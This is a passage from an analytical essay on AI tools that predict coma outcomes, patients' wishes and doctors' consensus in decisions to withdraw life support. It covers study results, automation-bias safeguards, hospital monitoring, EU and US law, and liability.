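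Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that 65.2% of respondents in the same Swiss survey programme wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811 participants, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would have been only about five percentage points more accurate.

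Only 9.3% of Meier's respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want CPR. A model could therefore correctly predict that a patient would choose CPR even though her choice rests on an overestimate. A physician talking to the patient's daughter can at least ask whether her mother knew how rarely CPR works.

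Language models have produced similar figures. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports 70.5% accuracy for GPT-4 in one experiment. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng considers the results comparable to those of surrogates. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025) instead compares GPT-4 with a typical caregiver accuracy of 50%. The model looks much better against that figure than against the 68% from the 2006 review.

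Some of these tests also use no answers from real patients. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* used 605 simulated patients, whose choices came from a statistical model of a kidney transplant study. Real people are probably less consistent. In one consumer-choice experiment from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models designed to imitate particular people predicted fewer than 60% of those people's individual choices.

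A prototype from Singapore seems far more accurate, but its study had only 15 participants. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and the system. In the study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), nine participants revised their preferences as they used the system. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, the system opposed a participant's first choice in about 12% of cases and persuaded the participant. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the system matched people's first choices only about 75% of the time. An unconscious patient could neither be persuaded in this way nor object. Choo, one of the researchers, warns against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success, because it could partly reflect acquiescence or automation bias.

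In critical care, the evidence comes from simulated patients. Reviewers in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* scored a language model's recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values.

### More than a correct guess

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that her surrogate should follow the answer. Software can help only with the factual question. Some critics go further and argue that a decision respects a patient's autonomy only if it rests on her own reasons and values.

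Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a son accurately reports that his father refused a ventilator, doctors don't ignore the report just because the son can't explain his father's reasons. The reply is persuasive when the patient stated a choice, but a predictor may attribute choices to patients that they never made. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions, for example by citing an old email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate.

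In that case, the email is the evidence, and the family could read it themselves. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes a system that retrieves such evidence for surrogates to weigh, instead of generating a prediction. This seems more promising for the woman in the coma. Her daughter needs to know what her mother said and when, and can judge better than a program whether it was a settled view or a passing comment.

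Patients' wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Defenders of prediction answer, correctly, that this is equally a problem for relatives and advance directives. A P4 might even have more recent information than a daughter who lives abroad, but one who visits every week may notice a change of mind that her mother never writes down.

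Predictions based on group data can also be wrong for patients who differ from their group. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a hypothetical system with data showing that 97% of strongly religious patients want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances, so it infers that another strongly religious patient does too. Out of 100 such patients, three would get treatment they would have refused, and the system's predictions for them would have the same confidence level as those for the other 97.

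Personal data should reduce this problem, but critics warn that a fine-tuned language model could fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues think researchers can test for and fix this technical problem. A small pilot study, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), found that clinical language models differ in their default values and in how much they respond to a patient's stated preferences. Two hospitals using different models might therefore get different answers about the same woman.

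Relatives who have made these decisions are open to software that predicts what the patient would want, but they want to keep their role. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. The surrogates wanted to control how predictions were used. They feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care and that the predictors might be biased against minority groups.

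Earp and colleagues agree that a predictor should normally support relatives, and hope it would relieve some of their distress. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. It would be useful to ask those patients again after telling them that software may be only slightly more accurate than surrogates.

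A more practical problem is that what a patient wants often depends on her prognosis. Suppose the woman would accept intensive treatment for a 10% chance of waking but not for less. A perfect preference predictor would return "continue" if her physician entered 20% and "stop" if the physician entered the model's 6%. If the 6% was wrong, the software would misstate her wishes because of a medical error, and her daughter would probably find a statement of her mother's wishes much harder to question than a number from a doctor.

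### What 36 Amsterdam doctors would do

Thoral and colleagues trained their Dutch system on the choices that doctors made in the team's experiment with hypothetical cases. For a new patient, the system estimates how many doctors would make each choice. It requires neither data on patients' outcomes nor a survey of their wishes.

Intensivists from two Amsterdam hospitals and specialists in choice experiments first listed the facts that might matter. After a pilot, the researchers invited 75 intensivists and fellows (doctors training in intensive care), and 26 intensivists and 10 fellows completed all 25 cases. For each case, they chose between continuing treatment, a one-week trial and withdrawal. The cases, which Thoral and colleagues reproduce in a supplement, were forms listing 12 facts, none of them a diagnosis.

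The researchers used the answers to fit a multinomial logistic regression, which gives each option a score and converts the scores into shares:

share choosing an option = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all three options)

Withdrawal always scores 0. Each fact raises or lowers the scores of the other two options by a fixed weight per step. Age, for example, has steps of 15 years, and each step lowers the score for continuing by 1.85. The table multiplies each published weight by the number of steps to show how much each fact can change a score.

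| Fact on the form | From | To | Change in the score for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 85 | −5.55 |
| Patient or family values | Future physical disability possibly acceptable | Most likely unacceptable | −3.28 |
| Expected lung impairment | None | Severe | −2.66 |
| Expected heart impairment | Mildest class | Worst class | −2.55 |
| Frailty on admission | 1–2 | 5–6 | −2.16 |
| Expected neurological impairment | None or insignificant | Severe | −1.40 |
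| Clinical situation | No improvement | Deterioration | −1.25 |
| Burden of suffering | Limited | Severe | −1.14 |
| Life expectancy before admission | Over 5 years | 6–12 months | −0.97 |
| Tube feeding | Not needed | Needed | −0.78 |
| Expected kidney impairment | None | Dialysis | −0.76 |
| Expected further ICU stay | Weeks | Months | −0.06 |

Age mattered most, even though the form listed frailty separately. The change of −3.28 for values means that the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it are divided by about 27. The effects of kidney impairment and length of stay could be due to chance. In the planning sessions, doctors had expected length of stay to matter, so they may learn from the experiment that they don't decide quite as they think they do.

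A hypothetical 70-year-old patient shows how the model works. He is slightly frail, isn't improving and is suffering badly. Before this illness, he was expected to live more than five years. His heart, lungs and kidneys should not limit him, but he will probably have severe neurological disability and need tube feeding. Both columns use the published weights and differ only in the answer about values.

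| Predicted choice | Disability possibly acceptable | Disability most likely unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 53% | 10% |
| Continue for one week, then review | 34% | 25% |
| Withdraw | 13% | 65% |

Doctors chose time-limited trials most often in intermediate cases, where continuing indefinitely seemed too much but stopping at once seemed premature.

Thoral and colleagues describe the model's fit as good, but on average it gave the option a doctor chose a probability of only about 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers measured this on the same answers they used to build the model. Intensivists and fellows differed significantly, with fellows giving frailty more weight, so the system's percentages depend partly on whose choices it includes.

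Four of the 11 authors have ties to Councyl, the company that developed the technology. One owns it, one co-founded it, and two work for it and helped analyse the data. The authors declare these ties and have published the data and code, so others can check the results.

### "9% would continue": information or pressure?

After a doctor enters the 12 facts, the system shows the predicted percentage of peers who would make a given decision, with colours showing which facts favour continuing or stopping. In the paper's example, the system predicts that only 9% of intensivists would continue. This estimate comes from an equation based on 36 doctors' answers about patients with no diagnosis, not from asking intensivists about this patient.

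The number estimates the opinions of the doctor's colleagues. That can be useful, even though it adds nothing about the patient, because the doctor supplied all the facts herself. Doctors vary so widely in these decisions that one who is about to stop treatment should want to know if 90% of her peers would continue. If they would, she may have overestimated the patient's frailty, or she may have a good reason that the form doesn't record.

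The same number can also put pressure on her. For the hypothetical 70-year-old whose values make disability unacceptable, the system could accurately report either that 10% of doctors would continue treatment or that 35% would not withdraw it yet. A doctor who saw only the 10% figure might feel almost alone in wanting to wait, although another quarter of her peers would choose a one-week trial.

Thoral and colleagues warn that the system may unintentionally reinforce majority opinions. They think showing a percentage instead of a recommendation partly reduces this risk. That is doubtful, since a doctor may find it easier to reject a computer's advice than the apparent judgement of 91% of her peers. Because the professional standard helps determine which treatment counts as futile, such a percentage could also start to look like a definition of that standard.

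The study didn't test how doctors decide with the system. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to see the percentages, only the colours, or neither. If the percentages changed decisions much more than the colours did, pressure from peers would be a likely explanation.

A majority can be a good guide to a factual question if its members are usually right and make unrelated mistakes. If each of 35 doctors has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right almost 90% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, it will be wrong just as often. Doctors who trained in the same system and learned from the same hidden outcomes may well share their mistakes, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it looks.

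Whether a life with severe disability is worth continuing is a question about values, and doctors have no special authority on it, even when most of them agree. Thoral and colleagues note that in similar experiments the general public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. They recommend testing the model with the public and patient groups, which would show where doctors' priorities differ from other people's. But knowing what most of the public would choose doesn't establish what a particular patient would want.

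The form may have no way to record what the woman in the coma wanted. She could accept needing a wheelchair, but not living without knowing her family. Since the form asks about *physical* disability, her physician would probably tick "possibly acceptable", and the system would count that in favour of continuing treatment, even if her mind was unlikely to recover.

Suppose the physician one day has three predictions on her screen: the patient has a 6% chance of waking, there is an 80% chance that the patient would refuse further treatment, and 9% of colleagues would continue it. The last two may depend on the first, because the preference predictor and the model of doctors' decisions both need a prognosis. If the physician based that prognosis on the 6% and the 6% was wrong, all three numbers could be wrong, even though they look like three separate reasons to stop.

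## What guards against over-reliance, and what do the rules require?

A hospital that buys the model can decide when its 6% prediction appears, what appears beside it, and what the physician has to do beforehand. These choices could affect how much weight she gives the prediction. Researchers have studied some of them, but not in real decisions to stop life-sustaining treatment.

| Safeguard | Testing so far |
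|---|---|
| Record your own estimate first | Compared with skipping the step only in other fields |
| Discuss the patient's values before the output appears | None |
| Train on cases where the model fails | Other fields only |
| Show a range and the patients behind the number | Clinicians' opinions, but not their decisions |
| Let the model abstain | Clinicians' reactions in a small sepsis study |
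| Explain the prediction | Several experiments with clinicians, mostly discouraging |
| Get a second, independent prognosis | Part of two trial protocols, but not tested as a safeguard |

### Before the number appears

If the physician has to record her own estimate of 20% before the software shows her the 6%, she can't persuade herself that she had expected about 6% all along, and the gap gives her a reason to examine the patient again. The clinicians in the experiments by Bruun, Festor and Parikh all answered before seeing any advice. But none of those experiments had a group that skipped this step, so they can't show whether it helps.

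Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. So this safeguard may reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. It may also have side effects, since doctors in Turnbull's experiment who had to write down a prognosis were more likely to plan to mention withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

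Some clinicians would prefer to work in this order anyway. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues watched 25 doctors training in intensive care work through four sepsis cases, three with an AI display. One doctor wanted to look through the patient's data before relying on anyone else's account of it.

The software could also hide the 6% until the physician has recorded what matters to the patient. The mother's remark about wheelchairs would then be in the record before a bad prediction could affect how anyone interpreted it. A 2025 interview study, mostly at a Toronto children's hospital, shows why this order makes sense. The researchers simulated an ICU handover for an imaginary four-month-old baby with trisomy 18, a severe genetic condition, who was on a ventilator after heart surgery. A simulated model gave a 60% chance that the baby would go 48 hours without needing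 the breathing tube again.

The 16 participants, ten of them physicians, said that the meaning of the 60% depended on the goals of care. If the parents would not want the tube put back, a failed attempt would probably mean death. Otherwise, the baby would go back on the ventilator. Nearly all the participants decided to leave the tube in for now. They thought the prediction was broadly reasonable but wanted to prepare the baby better before taking the tube out.

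Hiding the output has drawbacks. The daughter still needs a rough idea of the prognosis before she can answer, and in an emergency there may be no time. A hurried doctor could also type "values unknown" to reveal the number. Hiding the score from the physician does little good if a colleague can see it and mention it. In *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, Kusterbeck (2025) reports that Matthew DeCamp, an ethics researcher in Colorado, asks whether everyone should have access to such a score or only the palliative care team.

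Training could show physicians what the model's mistakes look like. The Toronto participants expected to learn a model's typical errors by working with it. But many wrong predictions of death go undetected because treatment is withdrawn, so a hospital would have to collect cases deliberately, such as patients who had a very low predicted chance of survival but woke after their families asked for more time.

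General training about AI is probably not enough to prevent over-reliance, since the physicians in Pakistan made more mistakes when given faulty advice even after a 20-hour course. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested more specific training with 24 people in a simulated process-control task. Those who had experienced rare automation failures during training checked the automated advice more carefully afterwards, though the researchers doubted that this was enough to remove the risk. The same training might make doctors too suspicious of a prognostic model, because a few memorable failures can affect their trust more than hundreds of correct predictions.

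### What appears on the screen

A physician who sees only the number 6% can't tell how many patients it is based on or what happened to them. A better display might read: "Of the 100 earlier patients most like this one, 6 woke, 34 stayed on treatment and did not wake, and 60 died after doctors stopped treatment."

She could then see that between 6% and 66% of those patients might have woken with continued treatment. Of the 40 whose outcomes are known, six (15%) woke. A conventional range that allowed only for chance in a sample of 100 would run from about 2% to 13%, but it would leave out the larger uncertainty about the 60 patients who died after withdrawal.

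Nobody has tested a display like this one, but the sepsis tool in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* used a similar idea. It compared each patient with the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database. The researchers removed all data recorded after a patient switched to comfort care, so that the treatment of dying patients would not distort the comparison. That step alone doesn't remove those patients' deaths from the predicted risk.

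The Toronto participants saw a summary of the simulated model's training, testing and regulatory approval. The summary reassured some of them, but they felt it didn't help them interpret the prediction for this baby. They most wanted to know how the model had performed on patients in their own unit. Several suspected that doctors' pessimism about children with trisomy 18 had influenced the data. A fuller display could answer some of these questions, but it takes longer to read. A doctor who sees a range of 6% to 66% may also choose the end she prefers.

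The model could also abstain when it has too little data. The sepsis tool gave no recommendation for a treatment that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received. Participants often found this unhelpful, and one said that the tool had more potential than any other they had seen but never gave an answer. The problem may be hard to avoid, because doctors most want help with unusual patients, for whom data are scarcest.

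A tool can influence a doctor even when it declines to make a prediction. The sepsis tool also showed how few earlier doctors had chosen the treatment, and in four cases Sivaraman and colleagues saw participants reject their own plan after learning that hardly anyone had done the same. In the ICU, a message such as "too few similar patients stayed on treatment to make a prediction" might lead a physician to think that doctors usually stop treatment in such cases.

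Mentioning an option can also influence doctors' decisions. For one sepsis patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of them did so. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered it. The numbers are small, but designers should think carefully before listing "withdraw treatment" beside a predicted risk of death.

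Explanations are the safeguard researchers have studied most, and Jabbour's experiment found that they did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The Toronto study suggests why. Participants saw seven displays of the model's reasoning, two of which contradicted each other about whether trisomy 18 raised this baby's risk. Many didn't notice the contradiction, and when the interviewers pointed it out, some assumed the model knew something they did not, while others began to doubt the model. More experienced participants were not clearly better at spotting the contradiction.

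Participants were also unsure whether a highlighted fact counted towards the 60% chance of success or the 40% chance of failure, and they often chose the reading that fitted what they already believed. An explanation may therefore make a doctor more confident without giving her any new information. The study had only 16 participants and used a hypothetical baby, so it can show how such mistakes happen but not how common they are.

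Drawing attention to the patient may be more useful. One sepsis display listed the ways a patient differed most from similar patients. For one woman, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked further, decided that the old problem had resolved, and judged that she could tolerate more fluid. A list of the features she shared with similar patients did not visibly influence any doctor. For the woman in the coma, the equivalent might be a note that she still has an unusually high level of sedative in her blood.

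### A second, independent prognosis

A second physician can protect the woman only if the two physicians make different mistakes. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 comatose patients would recover with continued treatment. Suppose each physician would wrongly predict a poor outcome for 5% of them, or 20 patients. If the hospital requires two physicians to agree and their mistakes are unrelated, on average only one of the 400 will get two wrong predictions. If both physicians make the same mistakes, the number stays at 20.

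The rule would also delay some correct decisions. If each physician alone recognises 300 of the 600 patients who would not recover, two independent physicians will agree on only 150 of them. So 150 more patients would stay on treatment longer, which some of them would not have wanted. TEMP-CARE and SED-CARE have a separate physician make the prognosis, but neither trial compares this with leaving it to the treating team.

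### What a hospital would have to record

A hospital could adopt all seven safeguards and still not know whether its model was contributing to deaths. Waiting for complaints won't reveal this. Benjamin Collins, a physician at Vanderbilt University, and his colleagues looked for ethics consultations involving AI and found none on record. Collins told Kusterbeck that problems may be arising without reaching the ethicists.

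To detect harm, the hospital would need to record at least four things:

- every prediction, including abstentions, with the time, the version of the model and who saw it
- the physician's estimate before and after she saw the prediction
- when the team withheld or withdrew treatment, and why, so that it can compare the timing at different levels of predicted risk
- the outcomes of low-scoring patients whose treatment continued, and why it continued.

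At first, it should also store the model's predictions without showing them to anyone. The table gives invented results for patients whose predicted chance of waking averaged 5%.

| | Predictions hidden | Predictions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Treatment withdrawn within 72 hours | 30 | 55 |
| Treatment withdrawn at any time | 60 | 80 |
| Treatment continued | 40 | 20 |
| Woke after continued treatment | 6 | 3 |

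The model predicted five recoveries in each period, but six patients recovered in the first and three in the second. With so few patients, both differences could be due to chance, so someone doing a routine check would conclude that the model was as accurate as before. Van Amsterdam's proof shows that the model's AUC could even have risen. But the number of early withdrawals almost doubled, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

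In both periods, 15% of the patients whose treatment continued woke. If the 20 extra patients whose doctors withdrew treatment had the same chance, three of them would have woken. That estimate is very uncertain, because three recoveries among 20 patients are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. Those patients may also have been sicker than those who stayed on treatment. A single hospital could detect a change in the timing of withdrawal, but hospitals would need to pool their results to learn much about recovery.

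Earlier withdrawal isn't necessarily harmful, since some of these patients may have avoided weeks of treatment they would have refused, so the hospital needs to record the reasons for withdrawal as well as the times. It could also introduce the display one unit at a time, in random order, to separate the effect of the predictions from other changes over the same period.

Comparing the physicians' two estimates would show how far they move towards the model's prediction. This would be especially informative for patients who still have sedatives in their blood, if the model has no data on sedatives. Physicians who move just as far for those patients as for others are probably not checking whether the prediction applies.

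The hospital also has to know what treatment patients received before it can interpret their outcomes. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. These patients had done well because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A doctor who trusted the low rating and kept such a patient out of intensive care could have withheld the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

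### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

Awareness is a modest goal, since most of the clinicians in Coelho's survey already worried about over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider could warn about automation bias in the manual, and a hospital could still give its doctors only two minutes per patient. The Act does place some duties on the hospital, including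 assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 contains a stronger safeguard, but it doesn't apply to medical predictions, including a prediction that a patient will never wake. The safeguard requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

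The duties for high-risk systems are not in force yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set two start dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include emergency patient triage, so this date may matter for some hospital tools. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the law firm Taylor Wessing gives the start date as 2 August 2028. This later date would apply to the woman's model if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

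The content of the duties could still change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. It also softens the duty on AI training, so providers and organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Systems already on the market before the relevant date can have a grace period, and they may stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly.

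In the meantime, EU device law counts software intended for prognosis as a medical device, and puts software in the highest risk class if it informs treatment decisions that may cause death. None of these rules applies to an ICH score that a doctor adds up in her head, because it is neither a device nor an AI system, but it could influence her just as much.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients a separate right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. A physician who weighs the 6% against her own examination and then decides with the daughter isn't making such a decision. But according to official guidance quoted by Holm and colleagues, human involvement has to be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.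 A physician who always followed the model might not meet that standard.

A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice may extend the right. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers a hospital that draws strongly on a predicted chance of waking. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject*, van Kolfschooten (2024) examines how the judgment might apply to medicine and finds that EU law gives patients no specific right to refuse medical decisions made with the help of AI. The AI Act creates a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not of those made with medical devices.

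People also need to know that a model was involved to use rights of this kind. The woman in the coma can't object, and her daughter won't think to object if nobody mentions the model. Van Kolfschooten says it is unclear whether doctors must disclose every use of AI. The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR when the new AI rules took effect.

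### American rules and professional guidance

Under a US law passed in 2016, decision support software counts as a medical device unless it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an EEG. It must work with medical information about the patient or similar material, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

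A coma model that analyses EEGs is therefore not exempt. The case for exemption is stronger for a score based on five facts, since the physician can check every point. It is weaker for a neural network that uses thousands of entries from the record, because she can hardly retrace how it reached 6%. The exemption doesn't cover software meant for patients or their families.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. The revised guidance is less restrictive for software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This change should rarely affect decisions about life support, where more than one option is usually acceptable, depending on the patient's values.

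Doctors may not review a recommendation even when they can. The physicians in Festor's simulation didn't look at the AI's explanations any more often when its advice was unsafe. FDA approval of a tool also doesn't give the family a say in its use. Collins told Kusterbeck that, outside surgery and research, doctors can use an approved AI tool without asking for the patient's informed consent.

Intensive care societies have written much more about who should decide than about software, and no major society seems to have issued specific rules on using an algorithm's prediction in a decision to withdraw treatment. But a doctor who follows the 2025 European guideline on cardiac arrest can't stop treatment because of the 6% estimate alone.

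Two expert consensus documents also cover AI in intensive care, but neither is a society's rule on when to stop treatment. The *Chinese experts' consensus on the application of intensive care big data* recommends building machine-learning models for decisions such as when to insert a breathing tube, with 74% of its experts in agreement. Intubation often begins life-sustaining treatment, so such a model could influence whether a patient receives it at all. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (2026) is a multinational consensus on how to assess tools such as chatbots.

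### Who is liable

Suppose the physician acts on the 6% prediction, treatment stops, and the daughter later comes to believe that her mother would have woken. Holm and colleagues explain that in England she might sue the hospital trust, either as the physician's employer or directly for failing to provide a safe system of care. She might also sue the company that developed the model. It could be hard for her to find out which of them was at fault.

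Holm and colleagues argue that doctors who rely too much on advice are often not negligent. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital tells her to use an AI system that outperforms the average specialist. The system gives a 76% chance of one condition, she treats the patient for it, and the patient turns out to have another. Overruling the system would have felt like overruling a senior colleague. They accept that she could be negligent under the usual standard if a specialist would have made the right decision, but they think it would be perverse to blame most doctors in her position. They are arguing about what the law should recognise, and a court might disagree.

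A doctor who overrides a correct prediction also risks being sued. In one of Collins's hypothetical cases, a physician disagrees with an AI system's recommendation to detain a patient at risk of suicide. Hospital policy makes her responsible for the decision, but she worries about being sued if she ignores the system. In ANMJ's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, the researchers McCradden and Stedman argue that a reasonable judgement has always rested on all the evidence, considered in light of the patient's situation. By that standard, the physician would need to show why the prediction did or did not fit this patient, because neither following nor overriding the model is a defence in itself.

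Causation may be harder for the daughter to prove than fault. In an English negligence claim, she would normally have to show that her mother would more likely than not have woken with continued treatment. If the true chance was 20%, she would fail, however careless the physician had been. Some American states allow claims for the loss of a smaller chance, but someone would still have to estimate that chance, which can no longer be observed. The label indeterminacy that misleads researchers therefore also makes it harder to hold defendants liable.

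If the physician overrides a correct 6% estimate and continues treatment, the woman might spend weeks on a ventilator or survive in a state she would have refused. A legal claim would then probably depend more on whether the doctors ignored her known wishes than on whether they ignored the software.

New EU rules will make it easier to hold developers liable. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured person can claim for a defect without proving negligence. But it isn't clear when a predicted probability would count as defective. If the model gave the woman a 6% chance of waking, and six of every 100 similar patients do wake, its prediction was accurate even if she would have been one of the six.

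Holm and colleagues would prefer no-fault compensation for patients, which New Zealand has had for most of the time since 1974. An injured patient there doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment. That test seems hard to apply to withdrawing life support, because death is the ordinary consequence of stopping a ventilator.

The safeguards may create evidence for a lawsuit. If the hospital makes the physician record her first estimate, its files will show that she gave the woman a 20% chance of waking and changed her mind after seeing the model's estimate of 6%. A lawyer could use this to argue that she abandoned her own judgement. Physicians worried about this may enter vague first estimates, or wait until a colleague tells them the model's prediction before entering their own.
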